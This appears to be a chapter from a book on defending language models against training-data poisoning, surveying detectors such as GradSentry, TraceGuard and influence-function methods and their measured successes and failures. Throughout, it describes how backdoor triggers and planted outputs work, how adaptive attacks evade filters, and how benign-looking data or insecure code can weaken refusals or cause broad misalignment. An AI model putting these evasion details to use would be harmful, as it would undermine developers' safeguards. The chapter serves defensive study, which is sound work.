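Chatbot training data has no labels to divide it by, but when an attacker wants one particular output, the poisoned responses resemble each other. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity to find poisoned examples in two steps.

The first step compares each response with one from a small reference model that the attacker has not poisoned in the same way. For example i, the method splits the response Yᵢ into sentences Yᵢⱼ and computes P₂, the percentage of each sentence's two-word sequences that also occur in the reference response. The example's confidence is that of its worst sentence:

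conf(i) = minⱼ P₂(Yᵢⱼ, Yᵢ,ref).

Taking the minimum stops a long, normal answer from hiding one planted line. Examples with a confidence below 10 are suspicious.

The second step turns each suspicious response into a TF-IDF vector, which has one entry per word. In the basic version, the entry for word w in text d is

tf(w, d) · log(N / df(w)),

where tf is the number of times w occurs in d, N the number of texts and df the number of texts that contain w. Words that occur everywhere therefore count for little. K-means then sorts the vectors into as many as ten clusters, and the method computes the average distance from each cluster's members to its centre. It keeps the loosest cluster as clean and flags all the others. In the bread example, the responses with the bakery link should form a tight cluster.

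In the main tests, on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, the method caught 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples and flagged almost no clean ones. Models fine-tuned on the remaining data never produced the planted output. Both steps were necessary. The reference model alone flagged 11% to 15% of the clean examples. Clustering alone did well at 5% poison, but at 1% it flagged 23% to 44% of the clean examples. It also ran out of memory on the full version of one dataset, using a machine with 256 gigabytes.

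When the three datasets contained no poison, the combined method still removed 4.7%, 0.04% and 9.4% of their examples. This is probably because it flags every cluster except the loosest, so it almost always removes something. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference step suits tasks with a narrow range of good answers. It therefore fits translation, where good answers share many words, better than poetry, where they may share hardly any.

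### Entropy of the gradient

Two gradient methods use the output layer, the matrix W that turns the model's last internal vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary. For a sequence of T tokens, the gradient of the training loss L with respect to this matrix is

∇_W L = Σₜ (pₜ − e(yₜ)) hₜᵀ,

where hₜ is the internal vector at position t, pₜ holds the predicted probabilities, and e(yₜ) is 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for the rest. Tokens that surprise the model contribute most.

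*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) introduces GraCeFul, which applies a discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG compression, to each gradient matrix. The method keeps the low frequencies, where clean and poisoned examples form more distinct groups. It then clusters the results and flags the smaller cluster.

GradSentry, by Zhao and colleagues, gives each example a score of its own. It keeps the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns and computes the 16 largest singular values σ₁, …, σ₁₆, which measure how much of the gradient lies along each of its main directions. It converts them into shares and computes the normalised entropy:

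pⱼ = σⱼ / Σₗ σₗ,  H̄ = −(Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log k,

with k = 16. If one direction dominates, H̄ is close to 0, and if all are equally strong, it is 1. Take k = 4 for a worked example:

| Singular values | Shares | H̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.68 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |

In the first row, the dominant value contributes −0.97 · log 0.97 ≈ 0.030 and each of the three small values contributes −0.01 · log 0.01 ≈ 0.046. The sum is 0.168, and dividing by log 4 ≈ 1.386 gives 0.12.

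GradSentry flags examples with high entropy. It fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and puts the threshold in the valley between the clean and poisoned peaks. If there is no clear valley, it sets the threshold to 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the high entropy to the fact that a poisoned example must teach both the normal task and the link between trigger and output. The formula for the gradient suggests a simpler explanation. Each token adds at most one direction to the gradient, so a two-word answer to which the model assigns low probability gives a concentrated gradient, and a planted sentence after the answer spreads it out. If this is right, GradSentry partly measures how much unexpected text a response contains, and it could also flag a long, unusual answer that isn't poisoned.

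### Sixteen tests with one planted line

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, using four question-and-answer datasets and four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, words scattered over several parts of the prompt, and a biblical style. By default, 10% of the examples were poisoned. They compared GradSentry with GraCeFul and with CUBE, a 2022 method that trains a small encoder on the data and clusters the encoder's internal representations. The table gives recall and then F1, both in percent, where F1 is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R. Ranges cover the four triggers.

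| Dataset | CUBE | GraCeFul | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100; 49–53 | 89–90; 94–95 | 100; 70–73 |
| FreebaseQA | 100; 37–40 | 100; 100 | 100; 99.8–99.9 |
| CoQA | 98–100; 31–50 | 99–100; 99.5–100 | 100; 99.6–99.7 |
| Natural Questions | 100; 35–71 | 98–99.6; 99–99.8 | 100; 97–98 |

GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 settings, but on WebQA over 40% of the examples it flagged were clean. Removing those clean examples did little harm, since the model's accuracy stayed within two points of the undefended model's.

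Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. After filtering with GradSentry or CUBE, the success rate was zero in all 16 settings. With GraCeFul it was zero in 15 settings and 0.3% in the other, even though GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poisoned examples on WebQA. GradSentry's perfect recall therefore made almost no difference to the final models.

ONION, an older defence, did much worse. It deletes each word of a prompt in turn and uses GPT-2, a small language model, to check whether the sentence becomes more probable. If so, the word may be a trigger. This can find a rare word inserted into a sentence, but a biblical paraphrase has no single word out of place, and attacks using that trigger still succeeded more than 92% of the time on every dataset. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that ONION caught every rare-word trigger in their data but also flagged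 59% to 85% of the clean examples.

GraCeFul's results vary widely between studies. On CoQA, Zhao and colleagues measured an F1 of at least 99.5%, while Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured 27% to 39%, with about a fifth of the clean examples wrongly flagged. Chen, Zhang and colleagues poisoned a smaller share of the data, 1% to 5%, and planted different outputs. A detector's score on one laboratory's attacks is evidently a poor predictor of its score on another's.

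This matters for GradSentry too, because all 16 attacks planted the same output, a line inviting the reader to click a link. The tests used four kinds of trigger but only one poisoning objective, so they are good evidence that GradSentry detects a fixed line added after a short answer, whatever the trigger. They provide little evidence that it would detect examples that teach a model to comply with harmful requests, where every planted answer can be different.

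### What the methods assume

All these methods assume that poisoned examples share some signature in the chosen representation. Examples with the same fixed output almost certainly do, but texts that each favour a brand for a different reason may not. Filters based on embeddings have failed to detect covert attitudes, as the chapter on review by people and language models describes.

Clean examples must also lack the signature. The bakery link stands out in a set where no clean recipe ends with a link, but it may not stand out in a set collected from food blogs, where hundreds of recipes could end with a link to the author's shop.

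Finally, the poisoned share must suit the method. Clustering needs enough poisoned examples to form a cluster, and a rule that flags the smaller cluster will flag the clean examples when most of the data is poisoned. Zhao and colleagues varied the share from 1% to 90%. Above 50%, the average F1 of CUBE and GraCeFul was 50% or less, while GradSentry stayed near 99%. Customers of a fine-tuning service who want to remove a model's refusals might well upload a dataset that is mostly poisoned. At 5% poison or less, GradSentry still caught every poisoned example, but its average F1 fell to 82%.

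*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tests poison that has no fixed output. The attacker wants the model to repeat questions that other people contributed to the fine-tuning set. The poisoned pairs are plausible exchanges about mathematics, with nothing harmful or garbled in them. With 50 of these pairs in the set, the share of other people's questions that the attacker could extract almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% for one model.

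To test detection, the team mixed 100 poisoned pairs with 5,040 clean ones. They ran three general detectors of unusual text on the prompts, on the responses and on both together, and they also asked a language model to judge each pair. Five of the ten configurations found no poison. CVDD, which learns a description of normal text and scores each text by how badly it fits, did best. Applied to the responses, it caught 39% of the poison with a precision of 37%, for an F1 of 0.378. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would give an F1 of about 0.02, so CVDD found a real signal. But the team had set the general detectors to flag 2% because they knew the poisoned share, which a real defender would not know.

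The test did not include GradSentry, GraCeFul or CUBE, so it isn't evidence that they would fail. The team also removed duplicate texts before running each detector. One detector's precision and recall on the prompts imply that only about five distinct poisoned prompts remained, so the hundred poisoned pairs seem to have shared a handful of prompts. Removing duplicates hid that repetition from the detectors. A method that looked for repeated prompts might have done better against this version of the attack, though an attacker could presumably reword the prompts.

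### Whether a backdoor differs from a natural feature

The assumption about clean data is the hardest to defend. Khaddaj and colleagues, whose general result appeared in the first chapter, pasted hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. The pictures remained plausible and the labels correct, but a hat in any picture then pushed the trained classifier towards "cat". Tennis balls already have this effect in the original dataset, where nobody planted them. Adding one to a photograph of something else can make a classifier label it "tennis ball". A detector that finds the hats by their effect on the classifier should flag the tennis balls too, and the pictures alone provide no basis for treating the two differently.

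Khaddaj and colleagues have an answer of their own, which is to look for the strongest feature. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature after training on k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example changes the result. A successful backdoor has to be strong at some point, since the model goes from ignoring the trigger to obeying it over a small number of examples. If a natural feature is stronger still, an attacker could use that as his trigger without poisoning anything, so a defender has no reason to worry about the weaker one more.

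The resulting method kept accuracy on triggered images between 83% and 85% in all eight attacks. It also required training 100,000 small networks for each attack, so it cannot be used on language models in this form. In one attack, there were so many poisoned examples that adding another changed nothing, and the measured strength fell to zero. The team fixed this by training on smaller samples, but they could diagnose the problem only because they knew which images were poisoned. The argument also applies better to an attacker who wants a trigger with a strong effect than to one who wants to make a model slightly more favourable towards Citroën.

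In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) filter poisoned pairs out of training sets of images paired with text. They argue that an attacker can make each pair look natural, but the poisoned pairs must together be strong enough to change the model, and this should leave traces such as repeated phrases or mismatched neighbours. When they weakened five attacks without changing the amount of poison, the traces faded too.

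Attacks designed to evade TraceGuard gave the argument mixed support. One cut the share of poison caught to 1%, but its success rate without a filter also dropped, from 87% to 8%. Another cut the share caught to 13% and succeeded 16% of the time after filtering, compared with under 2% for the version that made no attempt to hide. Hiding usually had a drawback for the attacker, but not always one large enough to stop the attack. Li and colleagues grant that natural repetition can leave the same traces, so a defender can use them to decide where to look but not to prove that an example is poisoned.

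Finding outliers may be enough for a fine-tuning set. If 2% of the responses contain a sentence that no reference model would generate, the developer can read a few and decide whether to keep them, regardless of who put them there. The indistinguishability argument doesn't rule out detectors whose assumptions a developer can check, and checking is easier when the set is small and the task is narrow.

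### Outliers on the web

These assumptions are much harder to satisfy in a web corpus. It has no labels, so a defender would have to group documents by language, topic or website before computing a mean for each group. It is also full of natural clusters, such as cookie notices, software licences, football results and hotel descriptions, and many of these are tighter than a set of poisoned documents is likely to be. A rule that keeps only the loosest cluster would discard most of these clusters. Harmless outliers are just as common, and chess notation, server logs and badly scanned parish registers may score as more unusual under a model than a poisoned page in fluent prose.

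Spectral methods also have difficulty when poison is rare. In the analysis of Tran and colleagues, a poisoned group whose mean lies a distance Δ from the clean mean adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two means, where ε is the poisoned fraction. The direction of greatest variance will point towards the poison only if this addition is large compared with the natural variance. With 250 poisoned documents among 10 billion, ε is 1 in 40 million, and Δ must be about 6,300σ for the addition to match a natural variance of σ². The condition that guarantees success requires about 15,500σ. If a representation has 4,096 dimensions and a variance of σ² in each, a typical clean document lies about 64σ from the mean, so poison at 100 times that distance would be visible without any spectral method.

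GradSentry doesn't rely on clustering, but 250 poisoned documents can't produce a visible second peak among 10 billion scores. The method would have to use its fixed threshold, which comes from short questions and answers. With so few poisoned documents, even a small false positive rate would mean flagging far more clean documents than poisoned ones.

TraceGuard is the nearest thing to a test on web data, since it works on image-caption collections without labels and without knowing how much poison they contain. Its main measure compares each example with its neighbours. For example i, it finds the k = 10 most similar images and averages the similarity between caption i and the captions of those images:

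S(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ ⟨e(yᵢ), e(yⱼ)⟩,

where e(y) is the embedding of caption y and j runs over the neighbours. A photograph of a teapot with a caption about a lighthouse gets a low value, because similar photographs have captions about teapots. Five further measures include the same comparison in the other direction, how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better. TraceGuard ranks all examples by several combinations of these measures, looks for examples near the top of more than one ranking, and sets the number to remove from the data itself.

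Over 19 attacks, TraceGuard caught 98.4% of the poison on average and removed 5.4% of the clean examples. The best competing filter caught 46.9% of the poison and removed 23% of the clean ones. After filtering with TraceGuard, 17 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time. But in one attack, TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

TraceGuard did worse in the tests closest to web conditions. From collections with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from several. More variety seems to mean more false alarms, and a web corpus is more varied than any of these collections. When Li and colleagues lowered the poisoned share in one attack, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four shares they tried below 5%. The share in a web corpus would probably be far smaller.

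A defender could raise the share of poisoned documents by searching one slice of the corpus at a time. If all 250 poisoned documents concerned one company and the corpus held 25,000 pages about it, they would be 1% of that slice, and the gap spectral signatures need to guarantee success would shrink from 15,500σ to about 24σ. But the defender doesn't know which company it is and would have to search many thousands of slices, nearly all of them clean. If each lost 5% to 10% of its pages, as the clean single-source collections did, the search would remove hundreds of millions of harmless documents along with the poison.

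## Tracing bad behaviour back to training examples

If a model keeps recommending the same bicycle maker, its developer may want to know which training examples caused this. The influence of a training example is an estimate of how much training on it changes a given output. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) treats this as a counterfactual question about what the model would predict if it had trained without the example.

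An influential example need not be an outlier. An outlier score compares an example with the rest of the data, so GradSentry can use gradients without a behaviour to trace. An influence score also depends on the chosen output. A page of random characters may differ greatly from all other pages and have no effect on how the model describes a Citroën, while an ordinary car review may have a large effect.

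Influence estimates can be used to find poisoned examples only if the defender knows the bad behaviour, the estimates match the effect that removing the examples would have, and the behaviour comes from few enough examples to remove.

### The classical formula

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Doing this for every example in Tülu 3 would take 939,343 training runs. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result from a single trained model. Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

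Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, start by giving an example z a small extra weight ε in training. Let θ be the model's weights, N the number of training examples and L the loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to a text. Training then finds

θ(ε) = argmin_θ [ (1/N) Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ) + ε L(z, θ) ].

At a minimum, the gradient of the expression in brackets is zero. The extra term pushes the weights away from the old minimum, and they move until the curvature of the loss balances the push:

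dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing z altogether corresponds to ε = −1/N. To first order, removal therefore raises the loss on a test output z′ by I(z, z′)/N, where

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

If z′ is a bad output, a large positive score means that training on z made z′ more likely. Some papers use the opposite sign.

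The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that this is usually false for neural networks. Developers stop training early, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Standard corrections make the Hessian invertible, but the result no longer estimates exactly the effect of removing an example.

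### Cheaper versions

The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out.

**TracIn** leaves out the inverse Hessian that influence functions use. One training step on an example z with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(z), which changes the loss on an output z′ by about −η ∇L(z′) · ∇L(z). The dot product of the two gradients therefore estimates how much a step on z helps the model produce z′. The original method adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training, but many later versions use only the final model.

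**EK-FAC** keeps an approximate Hessian. It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two small matrices, A for the layer's inputs and S for the gradients at its outputs:

H_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, and (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹.

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full Hessian block has 280 trillion entries, while A and S together have 34 million. Fitting A and S takes one pass over the training data. A second pass corrects the curvature along the main directions. Without this correction, the method is called K-FAC.

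**Low-rank projections** shrink the gradients themselves. Multiplying a gradient by a suitable random matrix gives a much shorter list of numbers, and the products between gradients stay the same on average. SimpleLoRIF, which Reddy and colleagues developed at the data-curation company DatologyAI, reduces each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix. It then stores two vectors, u and v, whose outer product approximates that matrix, so that each layer takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The score for a training example and a test output is

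s(z, z′) = Σ_ℓ (u_ℓ · u′_ℓ)(v_ℓ · v′_ℓ),

where ℓ runs over the layers. Like TracIn, SimpleLoRIF ignores curvature. It also computes gradients only for the last four of the model's blocks of layers. With a 600-million-parameter model, eight Nvidia H100 chips processed all of Tülu 3 in 61 minutes.

### A harmless text with a high score

Suppose a model has only two weights. Raising the first makes it answer requests straight away, and raising the second makes it talk more about pub quizzes. The bad behaviour is explaining how to cheat in a pub quiz, and training on such an answer would push the weights by (2, 1). The loss has curvature 2 along the first weight and 1 along the second, so H⁻¹ halves the first coordinate.

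| Training example | Push on the weights | Plain product | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt list of leek soups | (3, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| History of the pub quiz | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal to help a quiz cheat | (−2, 1) | −3 | −1 |

The soup list has the highest score, although it has nothing to do with quizzes. It teaches the model to answer immediately, and the bad answer depends mostly on that habit. Curvature can change the ranking. If the curvature along the first weight were 4, the soup list would score 1.5, below the history of the pub quiz.

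Something similar happens in real models. As Reddy and colleagues recount, He, Xia and Henderson searched ordinary instruction data in 2024 for examples that weaken a model's refusals. They gave each example z the score

g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe,

where g(z) is the example's gradient, g_harm the average gradient of harmful answers and g_safe that of safe answers to the same requests. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. None of the selected examples contained anything harmful. A disproportionate number were lists, bullet points and maths questions, which a filter that looks for harmful content would have no reason to remove.

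### Starting from a known bad output

Influence methods look most impressive when the defender already has a prompt that produces the bad behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, introduce RepT, which uses gradients of the model's internal vectors instead of its weights. For each training example and each bad output, it joins two vectors from one layer:

h(z) = [ H(z)_last ; g(z)_first ].

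RepT represents each training example, and the bad output, by joining two vectors. The first, H(z)_last, is the internal vector at the last token of the prompt, and it roughly summarises the request. The second, g(z)_first, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the internal vector at the first token of the response, and it shows roughly how the model would have to change to begin that response. RepT then ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vectors and that of the bad output.

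The team fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on sets with known poison. Two kinds of set each had 250 poisoned examples among 5,000, and a third had 100 false facts among 1,000. The table gives the share of poisoned examples among the 250 highest-ranked examples, or the top 100 for false facts. LESS is an earlier method that compares only the directions of compressed gradients.

| Poison | Random order | Classical influence | LESS | RepT |
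|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 10–23% | 24–29% | 97–99% |
| Backdoor | 5% | 4–6% | 5–8% | 99.7–99.9% |
| False facts | 10% | 28–43% | 18–26% | 88–98% |

Classical influence did no better than chance on the backdoor. Li, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the close similarity between clean and poisoned examples, and they also find that shorter responses have larger gradients, which distorts the ranking. The method may also fail because a poisoned example's gradient shrinks towards zero once the model has learned to predict the planted response with high probability, as the gradient formula in the previous chapter implies.

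RepT had some advantages in these tests. In the backdoor test, every poisoned prompt and every test prompt began with the same trigger, so the internal vector at the end of the prompt probably contained some information about it. The harmful test prompts came from the same collection as the harmful training examples. The team compared RepT with six gradient methods but not with keyword search, which might also have done well. Still, a defender with one bad output often doesn't know which word triggered it, and RepT could find other examples that contain the word.

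### Starting without one

Most defenders don't have a bad output to start from. Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, tries to find poisoned examples without one by measuring how each training example's influence changes when the meaning of a test input is reversed. If a test review changes from praise to criticism, an ordinary training example that helped the model predict "positive" should now count against the right answer, so its influence should change sign. A poisoned example links a trigger to "positive" whatever the text means, so its influence should stay strong and keep its sign. The method computes EK-FAC influence scores before and after the reversal and flags the examples whose scores stay strong with the same sign.

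Li tested this on 50,000 examples, of which 1,000 were poisoned. The method flagged 653 examples, and 23 of them were poisoned. Its precision was 3.5%, compared with 2% for random flagging, and its true positive rate was 2.3%. Li describes the method as needing no prior knowledge of the attack, but this test used the 100 test samples with the highest concentration of trigger keywords. The attack raised the share of positive predictions over 32 tasks only from 62% to 64%, so many of the poisoned examples may have had little influence to detect.

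A later version reverses or rewrites the test samples in six ways and compares the results. In a set of 1,000 examples, 3.3% of them poisoned, one variant found all the poisoned examples with 66% precision, and another found 91% of them with no false alarms. These results are much better, but they come from a different and far smaller dataset, so we can't tell from them how the newer version would do on the 50,000 examples.

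Li also poisoned 1% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to plant a fixed sentence as the answer. This time the test samples were the first 100 in the test set. Six of the ten highest-ranked training examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. After Li removed those 100 and retrained the model, the planted sentence no longer appeared. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so about 60 poisoned examples must have remained. The 15 that were removed may have been the most influential, but Li did not compare the result with removing 100 examples at random.

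In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) studied models that summarise documents. Their attacks reversed the sentiment of summaries, added toxic wording, changed facts or introduced demographic bias, all without a trigger. Their detection method fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, averages each example's influence over 1,000 clean documents, and selects the examples with the largest positive or negative scores. It then checks those examples for changed sentiment, toxicity, factual errors and bias. Its precision was between 85% and 92%.

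This works without a named bad output because the poison affects every summary, even those of ordinary documents. A backdoor probably wouldn't show up this way, since clean documents don't contain the trigger. The defender also has to choose the content checks, and the four used here matched the four attacks. When attackers adapted, for instance by using examples with only moderate influence, the full defence restored 78% to 82% of the models' original behaviour, compared with 85% when they didn't.

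### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is hard to catch with detectors that look for suspicious content. A security scanner can find the insecure code, but its findings give no reason to expect the fine-tuned model to give malicious advice on other subjects. Outlier methods also have no trigger or fixed response to find.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients reveal the connection. They collected clearly misaligned answers to non-programming questions from two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They then used SimpleLoRIF to score 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by their average similarity to those answers. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

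| Model and answers used for scoring | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Mistral, 24 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned model, its own bad answers | 0.604 | 0.865 |
| Same model before training on insecure code | 0.552 | 0.431 |
| Misaligned model, the other model's bad answers | 0.247 | 0.832 |

The Mistral result is strong evidence of a connection, since the two kinds of code look so alike, but the scores would still make a weak detector. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.865 would catch about 22% of the insecure examples at a false positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUC of 0.604 would catch about 2.5%.

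The connection was weak or absent before the models became misaligned. To screen a dataset this way, a developer would first have to train a model on it, see it misbehave and collect its answers. The choice of model matters too. When the Qwen model scored code against Mistral's bad answers, secure code got the higher score three times out of four.

The experiment also left out examples in which the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes. Training on these examples did not cause emergent misalignment, so they should get low influence scores if influence captures what an example teaches. High scores would mean that influence may only be detecting insecure code.

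### Removing a fifth of Tülu 3

Reddy and colleagues also used SimpleLoRIF to make a safer version of Tülu 3. Their target set was 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They grouped these into clusters, scored every Tülu 3 example by its similarity to the clusters, and removed the 20% with the highest scores. They called the remaining examples SafeTulu.

The main test was GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request to make the model comply. The table gives its success rate in percent, averaged over three training runs.

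| Model | All of Tülu 3 | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by LLM judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The headline figure of a 22% reduction is relative and comes from the Qwen model, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. Against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, SafeTulu lowered the success rate by 3 to 7 points. Scores on general ability mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset. The same filtered set helped all four models, although the scores used for filtering came from a single small Qwen model. This signal therefore seems to transfer between models better than the one from insecure code.

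For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack's success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as the team removed up to 20% of the data, then rose to 39.0% when they removed 40%. Past some point, the filter was probably discarding examples that made the model safer.

It may have discarded some of these earlier too. The 20% filter removed 39% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tülu 3 that trains models to handle harmful requests, and one of the removed examples in the paper is a flat refusal. An example's score seems to depend on its subject as well as on what it teaches, much as the pub-quiz history scored above zero in the two-weight model. Other frequent removals included failed attempts to run code and simple requests for a Python function. The team presents these patterns as only suggestive.

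Nobody is known to have poisoned Tülu 3, so the experiment can't give a true positive rate. It shows that influence can find a group of harmless-looking examples whose removal makes a model somewhat safer. That is useful, but a developer who wanted to identify an attacker's examples would still have to read about 188,000 candidates.

### Whether removal does what the score predicts

Other attempts to change a model by removing influential examples have been less successful. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They ranked the 12,000 examples by several methods and, for each ranking, removed the top 6,000 and retrained the model.

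| Method of removal | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe on activations | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC found more of the risky examples than random selection would, but removing them hardly helped. With about 800 answers per model, the difference between 12.2% and 13.9% could easily be due to chance. The method based on changes in activations removed slightly fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. A high true positive rate evidently doesn't guarantee a safer model, because it also matters which poisoned examples remain.

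Luo and colleagues studied this more systematically in four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on the models' tendency to admit that a question has no reliable answer, then selected the 2.5% at each end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing the strength of the weighting didn't help. But rewriting the responses while keeping the prompts moved the behaviour clearly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

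So the ranked examples were relevant, even though deleting them didn't have the predicted effect. In a similar safety test, the untouched model scored 79.2% on a set of harmful requests. Deleting the examples that supposedly weakened its refusals lowered the score to 78.4%, while rewriting their responses raised it to 83.1%. Rewriting also made the model worse at one test of harmless requests, lowering its score from 52% to 37%. A developer could rewrite the responses in suspicious fine-tuning examples in the same way, provided they know the right responses.

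Duplication helps to explain why deleting examples has so little effect. Suppose 250 nearly identical documents teach a model to produce gibberish. Removing one leaves 249, which are still enough, so the true effect of removing any single document is close to zero, even though together they cause the whole behaviour. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also names redundancy as a reason why attribution methods perform poorly. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) observes that each example's contribution shrinks as the training set grows, so removing a few changes little even when there are no duplicates.

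A poison detector only has to rank poisoned examples above clean ones, and a perfect estimate of the effect of removing each example would not necessarily do that. RepT's score measures similarity and does not predict the effect of retraining, yet it was far better than classical influence at finding planted examples.

### Behaviour without a few culprits

Removal also fails when a behaviour doesn't come from a small group of examples. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the Olmo 3 checkpoint from the end of midtraining on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours that appeared, such as presenting both sides of a question or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that an attribution method ranked as most responsible. Except for refusal, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random.

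Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less, whichever method chose the examples to remove. Most of the habits also appeared in models trained only on coding problems. The suggested explanation is that Olmo 3 had already learned these habits during midtraining as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any further training as an assistant brings them out.

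Planted behaviour may be easier to trace, because a link between an unusual trigger and gibberish can come only from the poisoned examples. Refusal was similarly traceable in these experiments. Removing the examples reduced it, and adding a quarter of the data back to a coding-only set restored it.

A model's preference for Citroën may come partly from planted reviews and partly from thousands of sincere ones. Both kinds push the weights in the same direction, so an influence score can find the texts that favour Citroën but can't separate the planted ones from the rest. The same problem arises when an attacker spreads a covert attitude thinly over many ordinary examples.

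### Attribution in pretraining data

Most of the evidence above comes from fine-tuning. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test in pretraining, using GPT-2-style models and up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained each model twice, once on all the data and once without the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of both Warsaw and Poland. If only the model trained on all the data learned the construction or fact, it presumably learned it from those sentences, so a good influence method should rank them highly.

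It did on average, but the results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right construction. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", the share was at most 30% in the largest model, while keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the share was at most 35%. K-FAC was generally the most reliable of the three influence methods tested, and plain gradient similarity was the least reliable.

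When the team traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Very short texts can rank highly because the method scales all gradients to the same magnitude, so a single matching word accounts for most of the score. If an attacker had planted a false height for a lighthouse, the top results might well include many harmless pages that only name the lighthouse.

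These tests also gave the defender some help. The scores for constructions and facts compared a correct sentence with an otherwise identical incorrect one, and for some constructions the method worked only with this contrast. The team also searched a sample of about five million sentences instead of the whole corpus.

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce toxic output by filtering pretraining data. They trained a model of 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on toxic completions, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by a third but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

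The team got better results by changing the method in three ways. They subtracted each text's influence on harmless completions, which stops common words from dominating the score. They scored single tokens instead of whole documents, so that a few bad lines in a long page could stand out. They also trained the model to assign the selected tokens low probability instead of deleting them. Together, these changes reduced toxicity up to tenfold while affecting only 2% of the tokens. A defender could use the first two to find a sentence planted in an ordinary web page, but nobody has shown that they work on deliberately poisoned data.

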